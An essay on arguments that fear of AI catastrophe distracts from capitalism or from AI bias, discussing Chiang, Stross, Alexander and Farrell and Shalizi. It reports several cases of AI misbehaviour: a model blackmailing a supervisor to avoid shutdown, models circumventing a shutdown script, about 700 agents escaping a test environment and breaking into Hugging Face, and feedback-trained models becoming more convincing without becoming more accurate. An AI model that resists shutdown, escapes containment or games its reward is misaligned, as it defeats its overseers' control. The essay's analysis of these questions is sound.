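# Claims that AI risk is a distraction from capitalism or from diversity problems

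## AI catastrophic risk and the claims made against it

Some AI researchers, philosophers and company executives believe that artificial intelligence could do harm on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity. Since the mid-2010s, critics have argued that this worry distracts from more real or more urgent problems. Some of these critics point to capitalism, and others to bias in AI systems and the narrow group of people who build those systems.

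Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People on both sides use these words loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treated "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less as synonyms in a 2023 article, and that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moved between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence. The distinction matters because a critic who thinks extinction far-fetched may still think that AI could help somebody start an epidemic.

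### What people are afraid of

The simplest fear to state is misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do deliberate harm on a huge scale, whether or not the AI has goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than known ones. Another worry is that chatbots will give expert knowledge to people with no training. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts guided.

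AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. AI systems invent facts and write faulty code, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) can do damage before anyone steps in. The damage a system can do depends on where people have installed it, so one with access to a power grid can do more than a customer service chatbot.

Most of the criticism is about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The usual explanation is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy instead. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making them more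 accurate. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

People could also lose control more slowly, by handing decisions to AI under competitive pressure until nobody can follow or reverse them. This passive loss of control could happen without any AI rebelling. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws a related distinction between losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to shape the world. Writers often assume, without explaining how, that the first leads to the second.

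### Why almost any goal might lead to a grab for power

An agent that walks to the wrong spot harms nobody. People who argue that this kind of error could lead to catastrophe usually rely on an argument called instrumental convergence. Its best-known versions come from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford.

The argument is that an agent with almost any final goal will do better at it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more resources and ability. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's example is a machine whose owner tells it to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without any hostility toward people, the machine would have reason to harm them, because they might switch it off before it could make more paperclips, and because their bodies contain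 matter that could become paperclips. On this argument, an agent needs only a goal and some ability to plan, not a survival instinct, to resist shutdown.

A machine that resists being stopped but fails is only a nuisance, so the argument usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Such a system could presumably foresee attempts to stop it and get around them.

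In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the argument moves too fast. The claim that power would help with most goals is different from the claim that most agents will pursue power, and much weaker than the claim that most agents will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but concern for other people and the rule of law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Agents have many goals at once, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care so little about their other goals that they will accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

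This seems right as a point of logic, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used formal decision theory to examine the claim that they will. He found some truth in it, but perhaps not much predictive value, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about.

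Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human values too well to make the paperclip mistake. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible reasons. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it will behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

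In the most detailed shutdown experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to switch them off. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that they could eliminate the behaviour in three models by explaining how or why to shut down. Confusion about the instructions may therefore explain much of the behaviour. Nothing in the task would have caused serious harm, either, so the behaviour falls far short of an AI destroying civilisation to avoid being shut down.

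Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies on deception, self-preservation, self-copying and five other properties. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. There are signs of danger, but mostly from artificial set-ups that may not carry over to real use. Their review covers systems up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the period up to December 2025, concluded that systems then lacked the abilities for loss of control. The Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident was nowhere near extinction, but it reached a real company's systems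 and happened after the period that either review covers.

### Two families of criticism

Most people who call the fear of AI catastrophe a distraction argue about society, whereas Thorstad argues about what machines would do. Some critics say the real problem is capitalism. Some of these critics argue that profit-seeking companies already behave like the runaway machines in fiction, and others argue that the pursuit of profit is why anyone would build a dangerous machine.

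The other group of critics points to present harms from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions and use in war. They often add that the industry hires from a narrow slice of society, and that this helps explain both the harms and the industry's failure to notice them. Researchers who work on present harms and justice mostly call their field AI ethics, while those who work on catastrophic risk call theirs AI safety. The two communities have sometimes clashed.

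Many people belong to both families, and some supporters of the distraction claim belong to neither. One is Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote. He said that current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

The main dates are these:

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, an influential book on how AI could threaten human existence.
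- June 2016: Kate Crawford, a researcher on AI and society, calls the fear a distraction from discrimination, in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*.
- December 2017: the science fiction writer Ted Chiang likens the feared machine to capitalism, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*.
- 2023: the Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety's statement warns of extinction.
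- April 2025: Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report experiments with 10,800 people.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* is one of many alarmed reports.

### Five arguments under one word

Different arguments about AI risk are easily conflated, as in an article by the journalist Mark O'Connell in The Irish Times in September 2026. Within a few paragraphs, O'Connell argues that apocalyptic talk attracts investors by feeding a hype cycle, that the apocalypse is a metaphor for rampant capitalism, and that people's attempts to make biological weapons with an AI chatbot are a real threat. All three claims could be true, but accepting the first gives no reason to accept the second, and neither shows how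 likely a catastrophe is.

There are at least five arguments here, and they turn on resemblance, identity, motive, attention and cause.

The argument from resemblance is that the fear of AI is a disguised picture of something else. Salon (2017) quoted Chiang as saying that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Of the five arguments, this comes closest to a claim that the risk is small, because a mere projection is not a danger. But that conclusion follows only if nothing besides the resemblance supports the fear. Instrumental convergence and the shutdown experiments are attempts to provide other support, so a critic would have to show separately that they fail.

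Crawford's article contains the classic statement of the argument from identity, that the fear belongs to a privileged group. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Crawford observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom an artificial predator might well be the biggest threat, while people who face bias already have enough threats. If that is correct, it is strong evidence about whose problems get attention. Who worries about a catastrophe does not affect its probability, but it can affect how far a listener should trust the worriers' sense of priorities.

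A person's motives are a separate matter from their identity, since rich and poor people alike can be sincere or have something to sell. Some critics say that people who warn of AI catastrophe benefit from the fear, because it makes their products sound powerful or steers regulators away from the harm those products do now. A sound argument of this kind would be a reason to discount the warnings, and it could show that they do damage if investors or lawmakers act on them, but it would not show that they are false.

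The argument from attention is the distraction claim in the strict sense. It holds that talk of catastrophe uses up concern, money or political effort needed to address present harms, which economists would call crowding out. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this argument, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future, and that it therefore distracts from real harms. None of these steps concerns how likely a catastrophe is. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the talk takes resources away from present harms. Whether that is justified depends on the size of the risk, so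 anyone who concludes that people should stop talking about the risk has assumed that it is small, or that the talk does nothing to reduce it.

On whether AI risk distracts from other problems, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the effect on individuals' concern, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on funding and regulators, which their experiments leave open.

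Another claim is that capitalism produces the danger of an AI catastrophe. Companies that compete for profit may cut safety work for fear that a rival will overtake them, or put AI in charge of things it cannot handle. This argument assumes that the danger is real, so a critic who makes it can consistently add that companies exaggerate the danger, but not that the danger is a fantasy.

### The genetic fallacy

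Resemblance, identity and motive are facts about where a belief comes from. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude from such facts that the belief is false. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accused Chiang of something close to this fallacy in January 2018, in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander noted that Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming and that some awful things go on in Hollywood, but that nobody should infer from this that global warming isn't a problem.

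The source of a warning can affect how much it should change a listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose that, before hearing any warnings, a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, a figure used only for illustration. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 have the danger and 950 do not. An AI executive who profits from sounding frightening would give a frightening speech in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 80% of the safe ones. The listener therefore hears the speech in 40 dangerous worlds and 760 safe ones. Since 40 out of 800 is still 5%, the speech gives the listener no reason to change the estimate.

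Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not. For the executive, the ratio is 80% over 80%, or 1, so the warning gives no reason to change one's estimate of the danger.

Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous at 5%, and a scientist with nothing to gain would warn of the danger in 60% of the worlds where it is real and 20% of the worlds where it is not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the scientist gives the warning in 30 dangerous ones and 190 safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, and hearing the warning raises the listener's estimate to about 14%. If a journalist then discovers that the scientist had a secret stake and would have said the same thing regardless, the estimate should fall back to 5% but no lower, because exposing the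 motive only removes the warning as evidence. To push the estimate below 5%, a critic would need a speaker who is more likely to give the warning when it is false, and such a speaker is hard to think of.

The objection based on the identity of those giving the warnings is strongest when it questions whether they reached their views independently. If a second scientist gives the same warning for independent reasons, with the same likelihood ratio of 3, the estimate rises from 14% to about 32%. If the second scientist just got the idea from the first, it stays at 14%. It is therefore fair to give less weight to a long list of signatures from people who went to the same universities and read the same blogs. The same applies to a long list of sceptics who all read one another.

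This arithmetic does not apply to evidence that does not rest on anyone's word, such as an experiment that others can repeat. Motive can still affect which studies people choose to run and publish. Risto Uuk, lead author of the review of 19 studies, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Uuk and colleagues think their sample probably over-represents striking results, since null results attract less attention. A suspicious reader has good reason to examine how they scored the studies. Three authors independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions, and the result was "weakly plausible", a finding too cautious to help a campaign much.

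## The argument that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism

Ted Chiang's BuzzFeed essay of December 2017 is the best-known version of the argument from resemblance. Chiang starts from two things Elon Musk said that year. Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation, and he told Vanity Fair about an imaginary AI built to pick strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more and more of them, and might eventually turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields, destroying civilisation and driving people extinct as a side effect rather than out of malice.

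Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, but that a surprising number of technologists believe it because they are used to organisations that behave this way. He says a tech start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, with little regard for the damage it does. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the repayments directly from their earnings.

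Chiang also thinks superintelligence is too vague an idea to support any particular prediction. One could just as easily imagine a kind genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can follow. People in Silicon Valley imagined something like a ruthless company, and Chiang takes this as evidence about them. He argues that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligent AI to pursue its goals without restraint because they did so themselves. Psychologists call this projection, which means attributing one's own traits to somebody else without realising it.

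The most original part of the essay is about insight, a word psychologists use for a person's ability to recognise their own condition. Chiang used to find it odd that the AIs in these stories could solve problems no human could, yet never asked whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea. Then he realised that companies lack insight too. The people who run a company can presumably ask such questions, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it, and it pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. Regulation could make up for this, but Chiang thought internet companies had escaped almost all of it. He found it ironic that people hoped to make AI "friendly" when society had done nothing to align Facebook's or Amazon's goals with the public good. He ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, though not necessarily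 to abandon it completely.

The argument so far relies heavily on the personalities of a few rich men, but a more recent version does not. Salon (2026) published an explanation of why successful tech companies make promises that may never come true. Once a firm saturates its market, it stops growing, and investors then value its shares at a tiny fraction of the old price because a share is a claim on future earnings.

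Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year. A share that will pay them £1 every year forever is worth £12.50, since £1 is 8% of £12.50. If they expect the payment to start at £1 and grow by 4% a year, the share is worth £25. If the firm then stops growing, it immediately loses half its value, even if this year's earnings are what investors expected. The fall is steeper if they had hoped for faster growth. A modest, thoughtful chief executive would face the same drop as a ruthless one. Companies could therefore resemble the strawberry AI even if Chiang is wrong about how executives think.

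### Corporations as slow AI

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* made the same comparison in 2013, before Chiang did. People who worried about AI risk had noticed the resemblance too. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that its readers probably already belong to an unfriendly AI (the "UFAI" of the title). It also says that companies are not very good AIs, because they are good at passing information down a hierarchy but bad at passing it up.

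The fullest treatment is a talk that the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave in Leipzig the month Chiang's essay appeared. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He was halfway through writing the talk when he came across Chiang's essay, and said he had been writing about the idea since 2010.

Stross means the phrase fairly literally. People made corporations, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They can replace any employee who stops doing the job, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. Their official goals range from electric cars to beer to life insurance, but a company that doesn't make money goes bust or gets bought, so every company has to pursue revenue. This is instrumental convergence applied to business, with revenue taking the place of power and resources in Bostrom's argument.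 And a company can sometimes get revenue more easily by changing the rules than by making a better product.

Stross's main example is the car. A car industry needs fuel, roads and towns with room for traffic, so it has reason to lobby for all three. He argues that the car industry, together with oil, road building and insurance, looks like a system for selling cars that kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect. Regulators did make cars much safer, but he thinks regulation tends to fail in two ways. Regulators who understand a complicated industry usually come from it and may go on serving it (regulatory capture), and some technologies change so fast that the rules are out of date by the time they take effect (regulatory lag).

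According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross agreed with Chiang that business leaders project their fears about their own companies onto computers. The text of the talk is milder. In it, Stross calls Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", meaning that Musk runs several such machines and hasn't noticed. Stross mostly uses the history of companies to predict what people will do with AI, such as aiming propaganda at individual voters and using machine learning to make apps more addictive. He does dismiss the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly transform the world, and compares it to a religion. He dismisses it because he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI "coming along any time now". That was reasonable in 2017, but it is a forecast about technology, and nothing in the history of companies supports it.

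Chiang returned to the subject on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast in spring 2021, saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", according to the transcript quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang*. He thought most fears about technology were also really fears of how capitalism will use it against people. He was answering a question about whether people should fear superintelligent AI that can replicate itself, according to NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. In 2023 he added that even an AI that always obeyed people could help corporations do as much harm as the consultancy McKinsey. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, discusses this claim.

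One way to test Chiang's 2021 remark is to ask which fears would remain if nobody could profit from AI. A translator who fears losing work to a chatbot mostly fears losing an income, and would have much less to fear in a country that guaranteed one, so Chiang seems right about that case. But a government laboratory with no shareholders could still mistakenly build an AI system that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction, so that fear would remain. This exception doesn't refute Chiang, who said "most", but it is the fear Klein had asked him about.

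### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Chiang's essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in January 2018. He begins by agreeing that companies resemble imagined superintelligences. Both are examples of what he calls optimisation processes, which push relentlessly towards one measure. Evolution pushes towards reproduction, capitalism towards money and politics towards electability, and none of them inherently serves the other things people value.

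Alexander objects to using the likeness as evidence that AI is safe. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that is no reason to doubt that black holes exist. He thinks Chiang's argument is even worse, because companies and AI might go wrong through a similar mechanism. Stars shine by nuclear fusion, and engineers hope to build power plants that use the same process. It would be very strange to argue that these plants will never exist because stars are the real fusion power plants.

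This objection is hard to answer, and it can be taken further than Alexander takes it. Just as stars are evidence that fusion works, companies, if Chiang is right about them, are evidence that people can build powerful things that pursue a narrow goal at others' expense, and then struggle to control them. That is a reason to be slightly more worried about AI.

Alexander next criticizes explanations based on projection. As a psychiatrist, he is reluctant to say that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well. He has heard of too many cases in which a patient says their husband hates the children, an amateur therapist decides that the patient is the one who hates them, and the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also argues that anybody can make up a projection story about anything, and he makes up several to show this. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything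 around them because he and other superstar physicists sucked resources away from the humanities. In another, Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

The parodies show that projection stories are easy to invent, but they can still be true, so Chiang needed a way to test his. If executives fear AI because they run ruthless companies, then the most ruthless executives should be the most afraid, and people outside business should be fairly calm. Chiang's own essay contains evidence against this theory. He considers Facebook one of the worst offenders, yet he notes that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is "pretty complacent about AI".

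Alexander also points out that the worry didn't begin in Silicon Valley. He traces it to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before tech executives did. This is a good argument against the claim that executives invented the fear in their own image. It is less good against the weaker claim that they found the idea easy to believe because it reminded them of work, since an idea that started with philosophers could still spread among executives for that reason. But the weaker claim explains only why some rich people agree with Bostrom, and gives no reason to think he is wrong.

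Some of Alexander's readers complained that he never explained why AI might be dangerous. He replied that he would answer Chiang's argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. A commenter called Sniffnoy pointed out that Chiang had argued that superintelligence could take almost any form. Others replied that this is not very comforting, because if a superintelligence could be any of a billion things, assuming that most of them are safe to live with shows a lack of imagination. Even the harmless-sounding mathematician might do better with more computers, and so might have a use for the matter that people are made of. This is instrumental convergence again, and it is open to Thorstad's objection that having a use for power is different from seizing it. Chiang does not make that objection. He treats every kind of superintelligence as equally plausible, which the people he criticises had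 spent years arguing is false.

### What Chiang was claiming

Several commenters thought that Alexander had misread the essay. One, komponisto, said that Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, the essay can't be an argument against AI risk, because it would work as one only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang argues the opposite. Another, danielsodash, suggested that everyone be friends and worry about both dangers. A third, yodelyak, noted that Chiang was writing for BuzzFeed's readers, not AI specialists, and thought he was right to connect the two dangers, because companies that care mostly about money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI.

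Much in the text supports them. Most of the essay is about companies. BuzzFeed had asked its writers to consider the forces that had shaped their lives in 2017, and Chiang's demands are all about how companies should behave. He worries most about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He even considers whether tech companies spread fear of AI on purpose, to distract people from what they do with user data, but he rejects the idea, partly because of Zuckerberg's complacency.

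But the commenters can't explain what Chiang writes next. He grants that the fears are probably genuine, but adds, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". In his view, they reflect technologists' inability to think of moderation as a virtue. He says people don't need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division, and compares thinking about friendly AI to planning for a zombie apocalypse, which he says is more fun than working on global warming. He took a similar view later, when he told Perrigo in a TIME interview that a computer which makes itself superintelligent is a really interesting story idea, but that it is "just jarring" to hear people talk as if it will happen.

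So Alexander is right that Chiang denies the risk, but wrong to say that Chiang uses the analogy to prove the fear absurd. Chiang takes the absurdity for granted in his second paragraph and uses the analogy to explain why some clever people don't see it. BuzzFeed's title for the essay, which Alexander gives as "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", encourages the misreading. Explaining why people hold a false belief is useful only once somebody has shown that it is false, and Chiang offers very little to show that. He says superintelligence is a vague idea, and he mentions AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became the world's best player of the board game Go within days. The program doesn't worry him, because its methods aren't useful for physical tasks, and a robot that could walk into a kitchen and cook scrambled eggs was still a long way off.

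The eggs were never a very good test of danger, because AI can be dangerous without hands, as it was when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Chiang's points about Uber, Facebook and the lack of regulation would be just as true if AI were also dangerous, so a reader can reject the essay's dismissal of AI risk and keep almost all of the rest. A commenter called vV_Vv tried to build the best version of the distraction claim from what remains, arguing that worrying about superintelligence while ignoring the harms of modern capitalism is like worrying about asteroids while living in an unstable building in an earthquake zone. This is the right kind of argument because it compares the size and nearness of two dangers, but it also needs an estimate of how far away superintelligence is, and neither Chiang nor vV_Vv gives one.

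### How a company can know better and do it anyway

The likeness that Chiang and Alexander both accept is about proxy objectives, which are measurable targets, such as profit or minutes watched, that stand in for what people value.

Suppose a social media company earns advertising income in proportion to how long people watch, and it can show them one of two feeds. With feed A, the average user watches for 30 minutes a day and ends up slightly better off, at +2 points of well-being. With feed B, the average user watches for 50 minutes and ends up slightly worse off, at −1. The company picks feed B because it brings in two thirds more income, although it leaves the average user 3 points worse off than feed A would.

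This can happen without anyone at the company being confused. Every employee might know that users would prefer to feel better, and might keep their own children off feed B. Alexander makes the same point about Facebook, where employees know that offline friendships matter but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

This also answers Chiang's puzzle about insight. He finds it strange that an AI could be brilliant and never ask whether its plan is a good idea. But the AI might ask, and conclude that the plan is an excellent way to get strawberries. Chiang thinks a superintelligent AI should realise that strawberry fields everywhere aren't in its own best interests, but this assumes it has some interest besides strawberries. The companies he describes show how little intelligence helps here, since they employ thousands of insightful people and, by his account, still act without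 insight.

Another commenter on Alexander's post defended markets by comparing capitalism to a home heating system. A thermostat works to keep a number on a dial at seventy degrees, and nobody complains that this is an inhuman goal, because the number stands for a warm house. The commenter argued that prices similarly stand for what people want, so a firm that chases money usually ends up serving them. The commenter mtraven answered that a system as complex as capitalism develops goals of its own, and gave the advertising industry as an example. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), a post on an economics blog, called Chiang's essay an incoherent mess.

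If users notice that feed B makes them feel worse, some will leave. Once more than 40% have left, those who remain watch fewer total minutes than everyone would have watched with feed A, and the company has a selfish reason to switch back. If the harm is hard to notice, or if all their friends are on the site, fewer people leave and the company keeps feed B. So the heating comparison works, and the market corrects a bad proxy, when customers can see the harm and have somewhere else to go. Chiang complains that it is almost impossible to run a business online without Google.

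A government could also change what the company aims at by taxing harm and subsidising benefit, so that each point of well-being is worth as much to the company as some number of minutes watched. Choosing feed A over feed B gives up 20 minutes and gains 3 points, so the company will prefer A if a point is worth more than 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, minutes. But somebody has to measure well-being. If they use a survey, it becomes another proxy, because the company will have a reason to learn which videos put people in a cheerful mood just before the survey appears.

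AI developers have the same difficulty, as in the experiment where training on human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate. This part of the analogy is sound. A powerful system rewarded according to a proxy will tend to exploit the gap between the proxy and what people want, and making the system cleverer does not close that gap.

### How far a company resembles a superintelligence

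When a company picks feed B, it does some harm, and people write angry articles, employees resign and parliament may pass a law. The fear about superintelligence is that none of these responses would work. Whether companies are a good guide depends on how much they resemble a superintelligence in other ways.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, which sounds like a company. But Bostrom's definition, as given by the EA Forum, requires a superintelligence to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very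 general fields. Existing companies are current systems, so no existing company can qualify.

Companies are far better than individuals at work that can be divided into many human-sized pieces. AISafety.info gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

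The most detailed comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. It uses the game of Go to show the limits of adding people. A company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have picked its best player, but it would not have played much better than that person and would have lost to the world champion. Boeing, by contrast, designs airliners far better than any one engineer could. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, is more cautious about the general picture. It lists ways in which groups can beat individuals, such as averaging many guesses, and leaves open how large the advantage can get.

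The table below sets out the main differences, mostly following Arbital and the summary of Bostrom.

| | A company | A superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff, and often more slowly | Could think and act faster than people can react |
| Copying | Has to find, hire and train each new worker | Could run more copies of itself on more computers |
| Internal coordination | Staff have their own interests and must explain things to one another | Copies could have the same goals and perhaps share memories |
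| Human workers | Can do nothing without them | Might need people at first and later replace them |
| Exposure to law | Courts can punish managers personally | Has no salary or freedom to lose, and might evade enforcement |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganise its staff but can't redesign their brains | Could rewrite its own algorithms |

The right-hand column describes an imagined system. Real AI systems already have some of these features and lack others. Copying, at least, is no longer hypothetical, since about 700 agents took part in the July 2026 break-in. On speed, *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that computer components can work ten million times faster than neurons. A machine wouldn't necessarily think that much faster than a person, because it might need many more steps to reach the same thought. A company, by contrast, thinks more slowly as a whole than its employees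 do. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can chase the thief as fast as any person could, but the company had to decide months earlier how to train its staff.

The human workers probably matter most. Arbital points out that tobacco companies have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, yet even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Workers can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Their interests also differ from the company's. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would get most of the benefit and the people who arranged it would go to prison, so this rarely happens. Companies pursue profit less single-mindedly than Chiang suggests because the people inside them have other things to lose.

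That protection depends on companies continuing to need people. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander explored what might happen if they didn't. Firms replace their workers with robots, then automate the corporations themselves. He imagines a result like a strategy game in which players mine resources to conquer land to mine more resources, forever. He says he probably went too far. But no person can refuse in a job that a company has given to an AI, so as a company automates, it becomes more like the machine people fear, and the right-hand column of the table describes it better.

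The best defence of the analogy came from a commenter on Alexander's post, "reasoned argumentation", who argued that an AI would need electricity and computers that somebody already owns. If it paid for them, it would have to compete with businesses that are very good at making money. If it threatened people, it would face governments with armies. Either way, it would be up against organisations with centuries of practice at stopping newcomers. Other commenters thought an AI might be so much more capable that this wouldn't matter, and one pointed out that no group of Amazon employees could beat AlphaGo Zero. The argument also overlooks that an AI can take what it needs by breaking into a computer, without paying or threatening anyone. The agents that reached Hugging Face did something like that, though they didn't come close to taking over the world.

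Arbital calls arguments like Chiang's "derailing" because they name corporations as the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. The complaint is fair when somebody interrupts a discussion of AI safety to change the subject, but less fair when somebody was asked to write about 2017 and thought that Facebook had done more than superintelligence to shape it.

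### Markets, states and language models as one family

If the trouble with companies is that they are huge, impersonal and indifferent to individuals, it is odd to single them out. A commenter on Alexander's post observed that communist governments are also excellent at forcing a whole society towards one goal. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have developed this idea much more carefully.

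Shalizi's blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argued that the industrial revolution was the singularity, and that it was over by the end of 1918. It left behind markets and modern bureaucracies, which process information on an inhuman scale and draw more and more of the world into themselves. Shalizi said they have a "drive" to expand, and avoided the word "purpose" because it sounded too human.

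*Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay by Farrell and Shalizi published in *The Economist* in June 2023, applied the idea to language models. The title refers to an internet joke that shows a chatbot as a shoggoth holding up a friendly mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H.P. Lovecraft's horror stories, slaves who rebelled against their makers. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) argues at greater length that language models really are shoggoths, and so are markets, bureaucracies and even democracies.

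Markets, bureaucracies, opinion polls and language models all condense more knowledge than any person could hold. A carmaker needs to know the price of a battery, but not how anyone mines lithium. A civil servant fits complicated lives into the boxes on a form, and a pollster turns millions of half-formed opinions into a percentage. A language model similarly condenses most of the text its makers could collect. All of these systems lose detail, and all can seem monstrous to the people they harm, such as a worker who loses a job because a price changed on another continent. Farrell adds that modern life would be impossible without these systems.

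This theory is better than Chiang's in one respect, because it explains why people fear governments as well as companies. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, people see in AI the large, impersonal systems that run their lives, rather than capitalism in particular. Many of those systems would still exist if profit were abolished.

Farrell thinks that understanding this should stop people from worrying about the singularity. Machine learning systems won't rise up in anger, he writes, "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. He gives too little attention to the words in brackets. By Shalizi's account, markets and bureaucracies completely transformed human life, and they treat people "like straw dogs", as things to use and throw away. Another transformation of that size would be worth worrying about in advance. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi calls language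 models recent and still minor members of this family of monsters, which leaves open how long they will stay minor.

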